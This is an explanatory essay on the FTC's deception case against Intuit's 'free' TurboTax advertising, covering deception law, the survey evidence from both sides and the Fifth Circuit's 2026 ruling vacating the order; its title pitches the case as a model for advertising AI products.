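# The FTC's Intuit case as a model for AI products advertised as free, capable or safe

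## What do US rules on bait advertising and "free" offers forbid?

In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices advertising, charged the software company Intuit with deception for advertising TurboTax as free when most taxpayers could not use it for free. TurboTax is the dominant online program for preparing US income tax returns. Intuit's advertisements had promised free filing for years, and in one series of television commercials the actors said almost nothing except the word "free". But the free version, TurboTax Free Edition, was only for people with what Intuit called "simple tax returns", about a third of US taxpayers. The case is relevant to companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products because they also make broad promises about price, capability and safety, some of which may hold for only some of their users.

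In *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's January 2024 ruling, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya described how people who did not qualify for Free Edition could still begin a return in it. A homeowner might enter her wages and then her mortgage interest, and only then see a screen where Intuit told her to buy a paid version to continue. Deluxe, one of the paid versions, cost $49 for the 2020 tax year.

Intuit settled with the attorneys general of all fifty states and the District of Columbia, not with the FTC, as it explained in its *Motion to Withdraw Matter from Adjudication* (2022). It agreed to pay $141 million and change its advertising, without admitting liability. It then asked the FTC to consider whether continuing its case was still in the public interest. The FTC continued, and its commissioners unanimously found the advertising deceptive and issued a cease-and-desist order, which forbids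 a company to continue a practice. In *Intuit, Incorporated, versus Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Edith Jones (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the FTC had to bring such a claim in a federal court and not before its own in-house judge. The court vacated the order without deciding whether the advertisements misled anyone. Jones restated the test for deception, which is decades older than the case, in the usual terms.

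### The test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and does not define "deceptive". The FTC (1983), in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, drew a definition out of its earlier cases. An advertisement is deceptive if:

1. it contains a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
2. the people it is likely to mislead are consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
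3. the representation, omission or practice is material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct.

Because of the word "likely", the FTC does not have to find anyone the advertisement actually fooled. The claim can be express or implied, and omitting information can also be deceptive. In a 1975 case against a car dealer, Peacock Buick, the Commission held that a dealer who sells a late-model used car at close to list price must disclose any earlier use that buyers would object to, because some buyers will otherwise assume there was none. But the Commission does not treat every omission as deceptive. A year later, it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that shoppers thought Alaska natives had made them by hand.

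The reasonableness standard protects sellers from outlandish readings of their advertisements. In the usual example, from a 1963 ruling, a baker in the United States may sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark. If an advertisement is aimed at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

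An ad can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a **significant minority** of reasonable consumers, and the 1983 statement does not set a percentage for that minority. If seven in ten viewers correctly understand that an offer has conditions they do not meet, but the other three reasonably conclude that it is open to them, the advertiser cannot defend itself by pointing to the seven who understood.

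**Materiality** is usually easy to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it generally presumes the same of claims about a product's cost, safety, purpose or effectiveness. A false price is the clearest example, because people choose by price. A claim can also be material if it affects what buyers do after the purchase. For example, the FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter.

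The FTC decides what an advertisement claims by looking at its **net impression**, the message that reasonable consumers take from the whole of it. Listerine's label placed a line about killing germs by the million directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the Commission found that together they amounted to a claim that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. An advertiser therefore can't defend a misleading advertisement by showing that it is literally true, and small print is a weak defence. Bedoya cited a 1953 appeals court decision against the Book-of-the-Month Club, which offered new members a free book in large type and explained in small type at the bottom that they had to buy at least four others. Qualifications are sometimes enough to prevent deception. In a 1973 case about a contest, the Commission accepted that the body of the advertisement corrected a possibly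 misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading it. In 1976, an appeals court rejected the Commission's view that no added wording could stop the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" from being misleading.

Under the **first-contact rule**, a deceptive first approach may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC applied the rule to Encyclopaedia Britannica, whose sales representatives misstated why they were calling, even though the householder found out before buying anything. The reasoning is that the deception brought the seller business it would not otherwise have had. Bedoya added that people lose time on a website before they discover that an offer is not for them, and are more likely to buy once they have spent that time.

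The rule against deceptive first contacts is stricter in some sources than in others. In its 1983 statement, the FTC wrote that a deceptive first contact "may" violate the law, and added in a note that whether a label cures a deceptive advertisement depends on the circumstances. Bedoya relied on a stricter version from a 1975 appeals court decision, under which an advertiser violates the law as soon as it secures the contact by deception. Intuit argued that the rule applied to physical shops but not online, where the full terms are a click away. The Commission rejected this argument, and the Fifth Circuit did not rule on it.

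**Substantiation** is the evidence an advertiser must hold before it makes an objective claim. Someone who reads that a battery lasts ten hours assumes the maker has some basis for the figure. If the maker never tested the battery, that assumption is false and the advertisement is deceptive, even if the battery turns out to last ten hours. Boasts that ordinary people do not take seriously need no evidence, but this exception is limited. The Commission refused to treat "electronic miracle" as such a boast when a company used it, among other exaggerated claims, to sell a television antenna.

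Under this test, the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Jones contrasted this with the old common-law action for fraud, in which the victim had to show that the speaker knew the statement was false, or did not know whether it was true, and that relying on it caused a loss. Evidence of intent can still help the FTC, because if a company meant to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that consumers who took that message from the advertisement interpreted it reasonably.

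### The guides on bait and on "free"

The FTC has also published guides to particular practices, and two of them concern offers that look too good. The Guides Against Bait Advertising, at *16 CFR Part 238* in the Code of Federal Regulations, define bait advertising as "an alluring but insincere offer" to sell something the advertiser does not want to sell. The purpose is to draw in customers and switch them to something else, usually at a higher price. Since insincerity is hard to observe, the guides list conduct that points to it:

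- refusing to show or sell the advertised product, or running it down in front of the customer;
- stocking too little of it to meet foreseeable demand, without saying so in the advertisement;
- demonstrating a defective example;
- paying sales staff in a way that discourages them from selling it.

A switch can also happen after the sale, for example when a seller takes a deposit on the cheap model and then steers the buyer to a more expensive one. The strict form of the first-contact rule appears here too.

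The guide on the word "free", at 16 CFR Part 251, dates from 1971 and was written mainly for shop promotions, such as buy-one-get-one-free deals or a free razor with the blades. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), a customer who must buy one article to get another free is entitled to pay no more than the regular price for the first, and the seller may not recover the cost of the gift by marking up the purchase. Several provisions make sense only for temporary offers, such as the one that a seller should not run a free offer on the same product in the same area for more than six months in any twelve. These provisions fit badly with a product like Free Edition, which Intuit has offered to part of the public for more than a decade.

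The provision on conditions is easier to apply to other kinds of offer. A seller should state all the terms on which a person receives and keeps the free item, clearly and conspicuously, at the outset of the offer. An asterisk leading to a footnote is not enough. If only some shops are taking part in a promotion, the supplier should say so with a word such as "some", "a majority" or "a few". The guide has no equivalent instruction for an offer that is open to only a few of the customers who see it.

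*Title 16* of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, still listed both guides in June 2026, but they are not binding rules. The FTC's index of guidance documents describes them as advisory, without "the force or effect of law". A company that ignores a guide still risks corrective action by the FTC under the statute, according to a provision of the Code headed *Purpose*. The FTC would then have to prove a breach of Section 5, and the guides show how it is likely to argue.

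### Three wrongs that people call "bait and switch"

People casually call almost any disappointing offer a "bait and switch." Three kinds of conduct are worth separating, because something different is untrue in each.

In bait advertising in the strict sense, a seller falsely implies that it is willing to sell the advertised product. For example, a shop advertises a $200 sofa that it doesn't want to sell, and its staff steer every caller to a $900 one.

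In a gated offer, the seller willingly supplies the product on the advertised terms, but only to people who meet a condition. Gating is lawful in itself, and student discounts work this way. It becomes a problem when the headline claim, the main promise before any qualification, omits the condition and nothing else in the advertisement makes it clear. The offer is real, but most of the audience may then wrongly think it is open to them.

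In drip pricing, the advertised price is untrue because it leaves out charges that every buyer must pay, which the seller reveals later in the purchase. Bedoya discussed such a lawsuit against Hyatt, whose website first listed a hotel room from $104 a night and added a resort fee on a later screen. The judge rejected the state-law claim because the site had adequately disclosed the fee.

Intuit's conduct fits the gated offer. By the company's own count, nearly 14 million people filed for free with Free Edition in a single year. Intuit benefited from gaining these customers because their taxes might grow more complicated and they might then pay, whereas a shop running a bait scheme gains nothing from selling the bait. People who qualified for Free Edition paid nothing, and those who did not had to buy a different version. This differs from a resort fee, which raises the price for everyone.

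The FTC did not need to show that Intuit's free offer was insincere, because it tried the case under the ordinary three-part test, which a sincere offer can fail. There is still an argument for calling the offer bait. The FTC's complaint used the verb "baits", and the offer clearly brought in paying customers, since an Intuit planning document recorded that more than 40% of new ones had started in the free version. The bait guides also warn that some sales of the advertised product do not rule out a scheme, because a seller may allow a few for the sake of appearances. But 14 million free returns are hard to describe as a few sales for appearances.

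Roughly two-thirds of US taxpayers could not use Free Edition, but only 14% of the people who started a return in it for the 2021 tax year saw a screen requiring them to upgrade. The 14% figure omits anyone who came to the website because of the advertising and chose a paid version from the start, or gave up before starting a return. The larger group matters more for judging deception, because Section 5 applies to what the advertisement led its audience to believe, including people who never opened the software.

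## Why did the FTC find Intuit's "free" advertising deceptive?

The FTC began investigating Intuit after ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published a 2019 series on how the company drew people into paid tax software. The reporters found that millions of Americans had paid for tax products when they could have filed for free through a government-sponsored programme. By one analysis that ProPublica cites, tax companies led by Intuit took in $1 billion from such customers in one year. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, also traced her investigation to a ProPublica report, according to the Associated Press story *Intuit to pay $141M settlement over 'free' TurboTax ads* (2022).

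The FTC's complaint concerned a partly different group: people who saw ads for TurboTax Free Edition but did not qualify for it, whether or not they could have filed for free elsewhere. D. Michael Chappell, the FTC's in-house judge, tried the case in spring 2023 and heard from 41 fact witnesses and six experts, some by deposition. He ruled against Intuit in his *Initial Decision* (2023). The commissioners then reviewed the record afresh and reached the same result in an opinion by Bedoya.

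### From the advertisement to the upgrade screen

Intuit's earlier advertisements promised free filing in full sentences. During the 2015 Super Bowl, a narrator told viewers that they could file on TurboTax "for absolutely nothing". In a later series, friends consoled a fisherman who had just been speared by a swordfish, telling him that at least his taxes were free. In November 2018 Intuit began the "free, free, free" campaign, with scenes in a courtroom, a cattle auction and a spelling bee. The cast of one 30-second game-show commercial said "free" about 35 times. Chappell counted at least 84,356 television airings on at least 721 networks by April 2022. Online advertisements for the free products drew more than 130 million clicks in the last two tax seasons of that period.

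Most of the commercials disclosed the offer's limits only in small, faint type at the bottom of the screen. A typical disclaimer from the first season stated that the offer covered Free Edition only and was "for simple U.S. returns". In later seasons, Intuit added an invitation to check eligibility at turbotax.com. In a 60-second courtroom commercial, the disclaimer appeared for about four seconds while a narrator said, "That's right. TurboTax Free is free", although Intuit did not sell a product by that name. Bedoya wrote that even someone looking for the disclaimers had to watch several times to notice and read them. In radio commercials, an announcer read similar words quickly over a jingle. Intuit's own marketing expert, Peter Golder, found that a tenth of the "free" advertising, including some search engine advertisements, had no "simple returns" wording.

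Intuit decided which returns counted as "simple", and it kept changing the definition. For the 2018 and 2019 tax years, a simple return was one that fit on the main federal form with no extra schedules. For 2020, Intuit also accepted people with unemployment income. For 2021, it excluded them again but accepted people who deducted student loan interest. Freelance income, share sales and itemised deductions, such as those for mortgage interest, disqualified a taxpayer.

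The TurboTax home page displayed "FREE guaranteed" and "$0 Fed. $0 State. $0 to File" in large type. To see the conditions, visitors had to click a small link with a label such as "See why it's free" or "Simple tax returns". A separate pricing page had a tool that recommended a product after people clicked on tiles describing their situation, such as owning a home. About 60% of new customers used the tool, but they could ignore its recommendation, and 53% of new users reached the pricing page only after creating an account.

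Customers who started in Free Edition saw an upgrade screen once an answer about their income or deductions disqualified them. On one of these screens, Intuit told people who had sold investments that they needed TurboTax Premier, at $79.99 plus a charge for the state return. Intuit told them, "pick up right where you left off," and let them pay out of their refund. Over the years, upgrading to a version without expert help cost between $35 and $119.

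Users could do a good deal of work before they saw the screen. Bruce Deal, another of Intuit's experts, looked at Free Edition users who tried, for the 2021 tax year, to report kinds of income that it did not cover. About a quarter of them saw the screen within 15 minutes and about half within 30. These figures count all the time the website was open in the browser, so they overstate the time some people spent typing. One customer compared this to spending four hours building an IKEA wardrobe and then finding that he had to buy another piece. He said he would buy the piece rather than throw the wardrobe away.

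### Why Intuit led with "free"

Intuit's staff thought the free offer had a more immediate benefit than winning customers who might start paying years later. Cathleen Ryan, a marketing executive, testified that the free advertisements raised awareness of TurboTax "beyond simple filers" and that the company believed this gave a positive return overall. In a 2014 strategy document, Intuit's marketers estimated that a free offer could bring in another 1.2 million customers. Intuit later planned to "lead with Free" because this got people to try all of its do-it-yourself products, including the paid ones.

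The company also knew that many people doubted the offer. It added the word "guaranteed" to "address skepticism of free", according to one internal document. Mary Ann Somers, then a senior vice president, said on a podcast in 2019 that Intuit built its "free, free, free" campaign on the insight that whatever else an advertiser tells people about a free product, "what they hear is free".

This evidence strongly suggests that Intuit understood people would notice the word "free" more than anything said with it, and that it expected to profit from people who did not qualify. The documents are less conclusive about whether Intuit wanted those people to believe they could file for free. It could have hoped only that a homeowner would remember the TurboTax name and buy Deluxe. In its post-trial brief, Intuit (2023) denied ever intending to imply that a product was free for people who were not eligible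 for it. The FTC did not need to settle this question because it does not have to prove intent.

### What viewers took from the advertisements

The commissioners first looked at the advertisements themselves, as the law allows when a claim is reasonably clear, and concluded that the advertisements conveyed the claim "you can file your taxes for free with TurboTax". Intuit argued for a narrower reading, because most of the advertisements named a particular product and that product was free.

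Intuit's own market research undermines the narrower reading. In September 2020 the research firm Ipsos ran a copy test for the company, a study of what people take from advertisements. It divided taxpayers aged 18 to 49 into five groups of roughly 200. One group saw only the TurboTax name, and each of the other four saw one "free, free, free" commercial. Ipsos asked whether they agreed that TurboTax "allows me to file my taxes for free". In the group that saw only the name, 33% agreed, compared with 45%, 45%, 48% and 57% in the other groups. A single viewing therefore raised agreement by 12 to 24 percentage points, among people who had probably seen the campaign before. In an earlier test of several commercials, Intuit found that only about 5% of viewers picked up the name of the specific product.

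Bedoya's second conclusion from the Ipsos test, that the small-print disclaimer made no difference, is weaker. He based it on the spelling-bee commercial, the only one of the four with the disclaimer, because its 48% was close to the results for the other three. But with about 200 people in each group, chance alone could produce or hide a gap of nearly ten points. The commercials also differed in other ways, so a more persuasive script could have offset a disclaimer that worked. A better test would have shown the same commercial with and without the small print. Still, his inference is plausible because the text appeared so briefly.

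Intuit also argued that reasonable people know that free offers have limits. Its research gave this some support: in a study during the 2018 tax-year season, only 22% of consumers were confident that Free Edition was free. A federal judge, Charles Breyer, made a similar point from the bench in 2022 when he remarked that "nobody thinks it is free to everybody". (He refused the FTC's request for an emergency order against the advertisements, but did not rule on whether they were deceptive.)

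The Commission gave two answers. First, many online services are free to everyone and charge only for extras, so a person who suspects a catch may expect a sales pitch for expert help rather than a rule that excludes her. Second, people can know that an offer has limits without knowing that the limits apply to them. A nurse with a mortgage may assume that the condition is aimed at people with complicated investments. One consumer testified that he took "simple" to exclude "some huge investor", and another thought that it depended on earning less than a certain amount.

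This second answer matters most for the case because the advertisements that clearly displayed "simple returns" would have been much easier to defend if viewers had understood the phrase correctly. The Commission therefore needed evidence about what ineligible people believed about their own eligibility, which Ipsos had not collected.

### Who wrongly thought that they qualified

Nathan Novemsky, a professor of marketing and consumer psychology at Yale, collected that evidence for the FTC's lawyers. In March 2022 he surveyed people who planned to file a tax return, had not yet done so, and would consider using online software. He kept only those who did not qualify for Free Edition. He showed them no advertisements because he wanted to measure the beliefs they had already formed from years of Intuit's marketing and from other sources.

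Novemsky separated people who had not filed with TurboTax in the previous three years from people who had paid for it in that time. In the first group, 52.7% wrongly thought they could file for free with TurboTax, as did 24.1% of the second. When he asked whether they thought their return met TurboTax's definition of a "simple U.S. return", 55% of the first group and 28.6% of the second wrongly said it did.

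Intuit criticized almost every part of the survey. Its most serious complaint was that Novemsky had no control group. Without one, he could not tell how many people answered as they did because of the questions themselves or because they were guessing. The Commission replied that it would be hard to find a control group that Intuit's advertising had not reached. It also noted that respondents had promised not to guess and could answer that they were unsure or lacked the information. These precautions probably reduced guessing, but Novemsky could not use them to measure how much remained.

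In the survey, 24.1% of people who had recently paid for TurboTax expected to be able to use it for free. Intuit thought this result absurd and took it as a sign that the survey was faulty, while Novemsky took it as a sign of how powerful the advertising was. Both could be partly right. But even if the whole 24.1% was noise, and the same amount of noise affected the people who had not used TurboTax, more than a quarter of that group would still be mistaken.

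John Hauser, a marketing professor who testified for Intuit, tried to show that many respondents had contradicted themselves. Novemsky had asked them to explain in their own words what TurboTax cost and who could use it for free, and then to choose from a list of answers. Hauser's team compared the two and threw out nearly half of the responses, which it judged inconsistent. Some of these exclusions look wrong. For example, the team discarded the response of an ineligible person who knew that the free offer was limited to simple returns but made exactly the mistake at issue by thinking their own return was simple. The person's reason was "I have just simple income forms".

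Intuit also objected that people could withdraw their answers at the end, when they learned that the survey was for the FTC. Of the 771 people who had finished, 164 withdrew. The Commission saw no reason to think that Intuit's supporters were more likely to withdraw. Novemsky also recalculated his result under the assumption least favourable to it. The table gives his main figure, calculated in the different ways the two sides proposed.

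| Treatment of the answers | Share of people who had not recently used TurboTax and wrongly thought they could file free |
|---|---|
| Novemsky's original result | 52.7% |
| Hauser's exclusions, after Novemsky corrected them | 46% |
| Everyone who withdrew counted in this group as not mistaken | 37.5% |
| Hauser's exclusions as he made them | about 22.5% |

Even the lowest figure is more than a fifth, which is hard to dismiss as less than a significant minority. Intuit also objected to the sample because fewer than 5% of the people Novemsky approached had responded, but that figure counts people he turned away because they were not in the group he was studying. Of the 779 who qualified, 607 (78%) gave usable answers.

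The survey is weaker evidence of where the false belief came from. About 73% of the mistaken respondents named TurboTax's advertisements, its website or both as a source, but people often misjudge where they picked up an idea. Chappell gave this part of the survey little weight, but the commissioners accepted it, partly because Intuit accounted for 72% of television impressions for "free" tax preparation between 2018 and 2022. Those impressions totaled more than 19 billion, or roughly 120 per taxpayer.

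The commissioners' inference is reasonable. Ipsos's copy test showed that the commercials made people more likely to believe in free filing, but it did not check whether those people qualified. Novemsky's survey did check who qualified, but it showed no commercials. Neither study alone proves that the advertising misled ineligible people about their own eligibility, but together they make it very likely.

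### Intuit's evidence that few people were mistaken

Intuit offered several studies of its own. One was a copy test of draft commercials for the 2022 tax year, after which about 33% of viewers believed they could file for free. Intuit argued that viewers had understood the offer correctly, since about a third of taxpayers qualify.

This does not follow, because many of the believers might be among the two thirds of the audience who cannot file for free. Suppose that 33 of 100 viewers qualify. If those 33 believe that they can file for free and nobody else does, no one is mistaken. But suppose instead that only 13 of the 33 believe it, because the other 20 distrust free offers, and that 20 of the 67 who do not qualify believe it too. The total is still 33, but three in ten of the ineligible viewers are mistaken. A researcher would have to ask each person both what she believes and whether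 she qualifies to tell these cases apart, and the firm that ran this test did not find out who qualified. The second case is plausible, since Intuit itself argued that consumers were sceptical of free offers.

Intuit made the same mistake when it concluded from a customer study for the 2020 tax year that nearly everyone who knew about the free product had used it. In the study, 48% of customers had known about a free product before choosing TurboTax, and 44% had filed with Free Edition. But Bedoya noted that a substantial share of the paying customers had also known about free filing, or believed they could use it, before they chose TurboTax.

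For his study of disclosures, Hauser invented a brand called Vertax, so that opinions of TurboTax would not affect the results, and showed two groups advertisements and web pages modelled on Intuit's. One group saw the dance-class commercial with its original disclaimer. The other saw the fishing commercial with a larger and longer-lasting disclaimer, which included the statement that not all taxpayers qualify. Hauser reasoned that if the original disclaimer had been hiding something important, the better one should have put people off. But 48.8% of the second group said that they would consider Vertax and would most likely start in its free edition, compared with 43.6% of the first. Hauser reported no statistically significant difference in how likely the groups were to start a return with Vertax.

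The Commission was right to give the study little weight, because its result fits both Intuit's conclusion and the opposite one. Both disclaimers may have worked, or neither may have, since both relied on the phrase "simple returns". Hauser neither asked people whether they thought they could file for free nor checked whether they qualified. And because the two groups saw different commercials, the swordfish may have attracted as many people as the stronger disclaimer put off.

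Deal tried to count the people who had paid because of a false belief. He started with the 55.5 million people who logged in to TurboTax or created an account for the 2021 tax year. He removed every group whose behaviour he thought did not fit the FTC's theory, and ended up with at most 510 customers, fewer than one in 100,000.

The number is so small largely because of the people Deal left out. He did not count people who visited the website because of an advertisement and left before logging in. He also removed 17.6 million people who logged in or created an account but left without starting a return or without finishing one. A person who came for a free return, discovered the price and left would be in one of these groups. Deal admitted that his method did not rule out deception for any particular person he removed. The 17.6 million is not an estimate of how many people Intuit misled,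 because people abandon tax software for many reasons, and Intuit pointed out that they gave up on its free and paid products at similar rates. The Commission did not need a count, because an advertisement only has to be likely to mislead.

The complaints were similarly inconclusive. The FTC's lawyers had found 228 relevant ones in the agency's own database, covering more than six years. Intuit called that number "paltry", and Golder accepted only 120 of them. The lawyers responded with over 3,800 customer reviews for the 2021 tax year alone, including one that read "ADVERTISES FREE, FREE, FREE, BUT ITS ACTUALLY FEE, FEE, FEE!" Only people who had finished filing with TurboTax could leave such a review, so the total excludes anyone who quit in disgust before then. But 3,800 is still a small number for a product with tens of millions of users.

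Low complaint numbers are weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Bedoya cited research by Devesh Raval, who found that victims complain least often about frauds that affect very many people. A customer may also blame her taxes rather than the advertisement if she reads on an upgrade screen that her "tax situation" requires a paid product. The reviews show that some customers felt cheated and why, but they can't show how common this was.

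### One-third of taxpayers or half of online filers?

Intuit and the FTC disagreed about which group to use when calculating the share of people who qualified for the free offer. An Intuit employee testified that about 60 million of the 160 million returns filed in 2022 would have qualified for Free Edition. Intuit wanted to count only people in the market for online tax preparation, and said about half of them qualified.

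The Commission chose all taxpayers, because companies advertise partly to get people who file on paper or through an accountant to switch. TurboTax already had 73% of online sales in 2021, so it would have been odd for Intuit to aim its Super Bowl commercials only at people who already used tax software. Intuit's own planners had also used the broader measure when they wrote that the company should look for ways to expand eligibility beyond "the ~35% eligibility we have today", without making the product free for everyone.

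The Commission has the better argument about the television audience, though Intuit's figure may be closer for people who search for tax software online. The outcome is the same with either figure. An advertisement that tells every viewer she can file for free is false for two-thirds of viewers by the Commission's figure and half by Intuit's, and both are far more than a significant minority.

The two fractions give the share of people for whom the claim would be false, not the share who believed it, so they don't measure deception. Bedoya could move quickly from a false claim to a deceptive one because the FTC treats false claims as likely to mislead. But this step depends on the Commission having read the advertisements correctly. If viewers had instead understood that TurboTax was free for some people and that they had to check whether they qualified, the claim would have been true however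 many people didn't qualify.

### Could the website correct the advertisement?

Intuit's main legal defence was that people had to visit its website to use TurboTax and could read the conditions there before paying. It cited court decisions that allowed the back of a food package to clarify an ambiguous statement on the front. The website's pricing page also had a tool that greyed out Free Edition when a homeowner clicked the relevant tile.

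The Commission disagreed with Intuit on the law and the facts. It relied on the first-contact rule, under which later disclosures do not excuse a deceptive first approach. Intuit said that no one had applied this rule to online sales, but a federal court in Nevada had applied it to emails and banner advertisements in 2011. Intuit also cited two lawsuits over hotel resort fees, but these were brought under state law, and the judges did not discuss the rule. On the comparison with food packets, Bedoya pointed out that a shopper can turn one over during the first contact. A web page is not part of a television viewer's first contact with an advertisement.

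Intuit's best precedent was a 2018 case in which the FTC sued the satellite television company DirecTV over how it advertised its prices. The judge found that the advertisements were not likely to mislead and had not brought in customers by deception. But he also found that the advertisements themselves adequately disclosed the details. The case therefore helps Intuit only if its own disclaimers were adequate, which was the point in dispute.

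The FTC's factual argument is more convincing than its legal one. The website repeated the "free" promise in large type and put the conditions behind a small link. Novemsky explained that few people would click on the link because someone who already thinks her return is simple has no reason to look up what "simple" means. The invitation to "see if you qualify" has the same problem, since it is useful mainly to people who have some doubt. The recommendation tool helped protect those who used it, but its tiles did not cover every situation that disqualified a taxpayer.

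Search advertisements leave more room for disagreement, because someone who clicks on one may reach the Free Edition page a second later, while someone who sees a television commercial may not visit the site for days. By the 2019 tax year, the Free Edition page mentioned "simple tax returns" near the top. If Intuit had put a plain list of conditions at the top of that page, a court might reasonably have treated the advertisement and the page as a single contact. Intuit did not, so the Commission never had to decide such a case.

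### Which advertisements the reasoning fits best

The Commission judged each advertisement separately, and its reasoning is strongest for those that mentioned no limit on the free offer, such as some of the search advertisements, and for the commercials that showed the limit only briefly, in faint type. The surveys are hardly necessary for these, since anyone can see that 35 repetitions of "free" outweigh a few seconds of small print. Judge Breyer, who refused the emergency order, had still singled out three such videos as the most "plausibly deceptive".

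The finding is easier to dispute for ads in which people could easily see or hear the words "simple returns". For these, the Commission relied on its view that the phrase itself is misleading, which only Novemsky's survey tested. His result on this question is stronger than his result on free filing, because neither Hauser's exclusions nor the complaint about leading questions applied to it, but it still lacked a control group. Intuit argued that the phrase was standard in the industry and that the government used it too. However, its federal examples were a 2008 IRS slideshow and a 2022 report to Congress, and few consumers are likely to have read either. Its competitor H&R Block used the same phrase but defined it differently, to include unemployment income.

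The hardest advertisements to judge are from the 2022 tax year, after Intuit's settlement with the states. In the commercials that made the "free" claim aloud, the narrators now said that viewers could file a "simple return" for free and told them to see if they qualified. A commissioner who doubted Novemsky's survey could have found these acceptable. Intuit's wording was less careful in some of that year's other advertisements. At oral argument, its lawyers presented a search advertisement as an example of the company's newer, clearer style. The headline offered "Free Simple Tax Filing Online", which sounds like a promise that filing will be easy.

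## What is left of the Intuit case, and who can enforce its principle?

The FTC's order against Intuit no longer has legal force, but Section 5, the law behind it, still forbids advertising that is likely to mislead a significant minority of reasonable people about whether an offer is open to them. The Fifth Circuit's ruling changed where the FTC must prove such a case and, indirectly, how much it can win.

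### From the emergency motion to the vacated order

The FTC and some state attorneys general sent Intuit a draft complaint in June 2021, according to the company's quarterly report to investors (Intuit, 2026). In late March 2022, the FTC filed a complaint inside the agency, where its own judge would hold the trial, and asked a federal court in northern California to stop the advertising until that trial was over. Judge Breyer refused on 22 April. The tax deadline had just passed, so an emergency order could no longer prevent much harm, and Intuit had already withdrawn several of the most doubtful advertisements. The company had decided in March to drop its "free, free, free" videos, on the day its lawyers met Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair.

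The states settled with Intuit on 4 May 2022. Thirty-four attorneys general had been negotiating, and the rest joined in time for the agreement, which also ended actions by the Los Angeles city attorney and Santa Clara County. The Associated Press reported that nearly 4.4 million taxpayers would share the $141 million. That is about $32 each, slightly less than the price of the cheapest upgrade. The money was for people who had paid Intuit although they qualified for the government-sponsored Free File programme, a partly different group from the one in the FTC's case. The settlement also bans the "free, free, free" commercials and requires Intuit to disclose the limits of its free offers. California's attorney general can enforce these terms in court.

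Intuit argued that the settlement left the FTC with nothing more to gain and asked it to reconsider the case. Under FTC rules, that request automatically suspended the in-house proceedings, but the FTC soon resumed them. The trial before Chappell opened in March 2023, and he ruled against Intuit that August. The commissioners upheld his decision in January 2024 and issued a twenty-year order with no financial penalty. The order took effect on 23 March 2024, while Intuit's appeal was pending, and remained in force until the Fifth Circuit vacated it on 20 March 2026.

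The government had until 18 June to ask the Supreme Court to review that ruling, but the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told the Speaker of the House in a letter of 9 June that it would not. It explained that the Fifth Circuit had largely followed a recent Supreme Court decision, that the ruling covered only deceptive advertising, and that the FTC could still bring such claims in federal court. It also noted that the argument about whether an order to stop a practice should be treated differently from a fine had not been fully developed in the litigation. The government can therefore still make that argument in a later case.

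The Fifth Circuit sent the Intuit case back to the FTC instead of dismissing it. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the FTC has acted on the case or filed a new suit against the company.

### Why the Fifth Circuit vacated the order

Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to the federal courts, and the Supreme Court has long distinguished two kinds of claim under it. Only a court may decide claims about **private rights**, the kind that people traditionally took to a court of common law, which mostly awarded money, or a court of equity, which could order someone to stop doing something. Congress may let an agency decide claims about **public rights**, such as disputes over taxes, immigration or public benefits. Intuit's appeal therefore depended on whether deceptive advertising claims concern private or public rights.

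The Supreme Court had decided a similar question in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had fined a hedge fund manager for securities fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that he was entitled to a jury trial in federal court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the remedy mattered most, because fines are meant to punish and common-law courts traditionally imposed punishment. The close relationship between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed the result, and it was also why the Court refused to treat the claim as a matter of public rights.

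Jones compared deceptive advertising with fraud in the same way. Both involve a false statement about something that matters to the buyer. English judges recognised a claim for deceit by 1789, and American courts of equity later ordered businesses to stop misleading advertising that harmed their rivals. Jones accepted that the FTC, unlike a fraud victim, does not have to prove intent or harm. But the SEC did not have to prove harm either, and the Supreme Court had still found securities fraud close enough to common-law fraud.

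She also relied on shared vocabulary, which is the weakest part of the comparison. Her examples came mostly from the FTC's complaint and opinion, including the verb "baits" and a passage in which Bedoya discussed how rarely victims of mass fraud complain. These show how the FTC's lawyers and commissioners wrote about the case, but they are weak evidence of what Congress meant by "deceptive". The law firm Sidley, in *Fifth Circuit Holds U.S. FTC's In-House Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claim Unconstitutional* (2026), pointed out that agency complaints are often full of such language, which could now hurt agencies trying to distinguish their cases from this one.

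The FTC raised several objections:

- **The old claims were much narrower.** A rival often had to prove that it would have made the lost sales itself, and a consumer might have to show that he had dealt directly with the seller. Jones replied that a wrong can exist even if the law makes it hard to get a remedy, and that Congress does not create a new kind of claim by removing the obstacles.
- **The Supreme Court had allowed agencies to decide new kinds of claim.** In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), it let an agency fine employers who broke workplace safety rules. Jones distinguished those rules, which resembled a detailed building code, from a general ban on deception. She added that the FTC had been able to take deceptive advertising to court since the 1970s.
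- **The FTC acts for the public.** Jones considered this circular, because the government could say the same of almost any case it brings.
- **The FTC had decided such cases for 110 years.** Appeals courts had upheld its power to do so in several decisions between 1920 and 1939. Jones answered that those courts had not considered the distinction between private and public rights, and that long practice cannot turn one into the other.

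Jones's most debatable step concerns the remedy. In *Jarkesy*, the SEC had imposed a fine, while the FTC had only ordered Intuit to change its advertising, which is closer to an injunction from a court of equity. Jones reasoned that Article III covers both law and equity, and that the difference would matter only if Intuit had claimed a right to a jury, which it had not. An 1856 Supreme Court decision that expressly included suits in equity gives this reasoning good support. But *Jarkesy* did not decide whether an agency may issue an order that carries no fine, so another appeals court could reasonably disagree.

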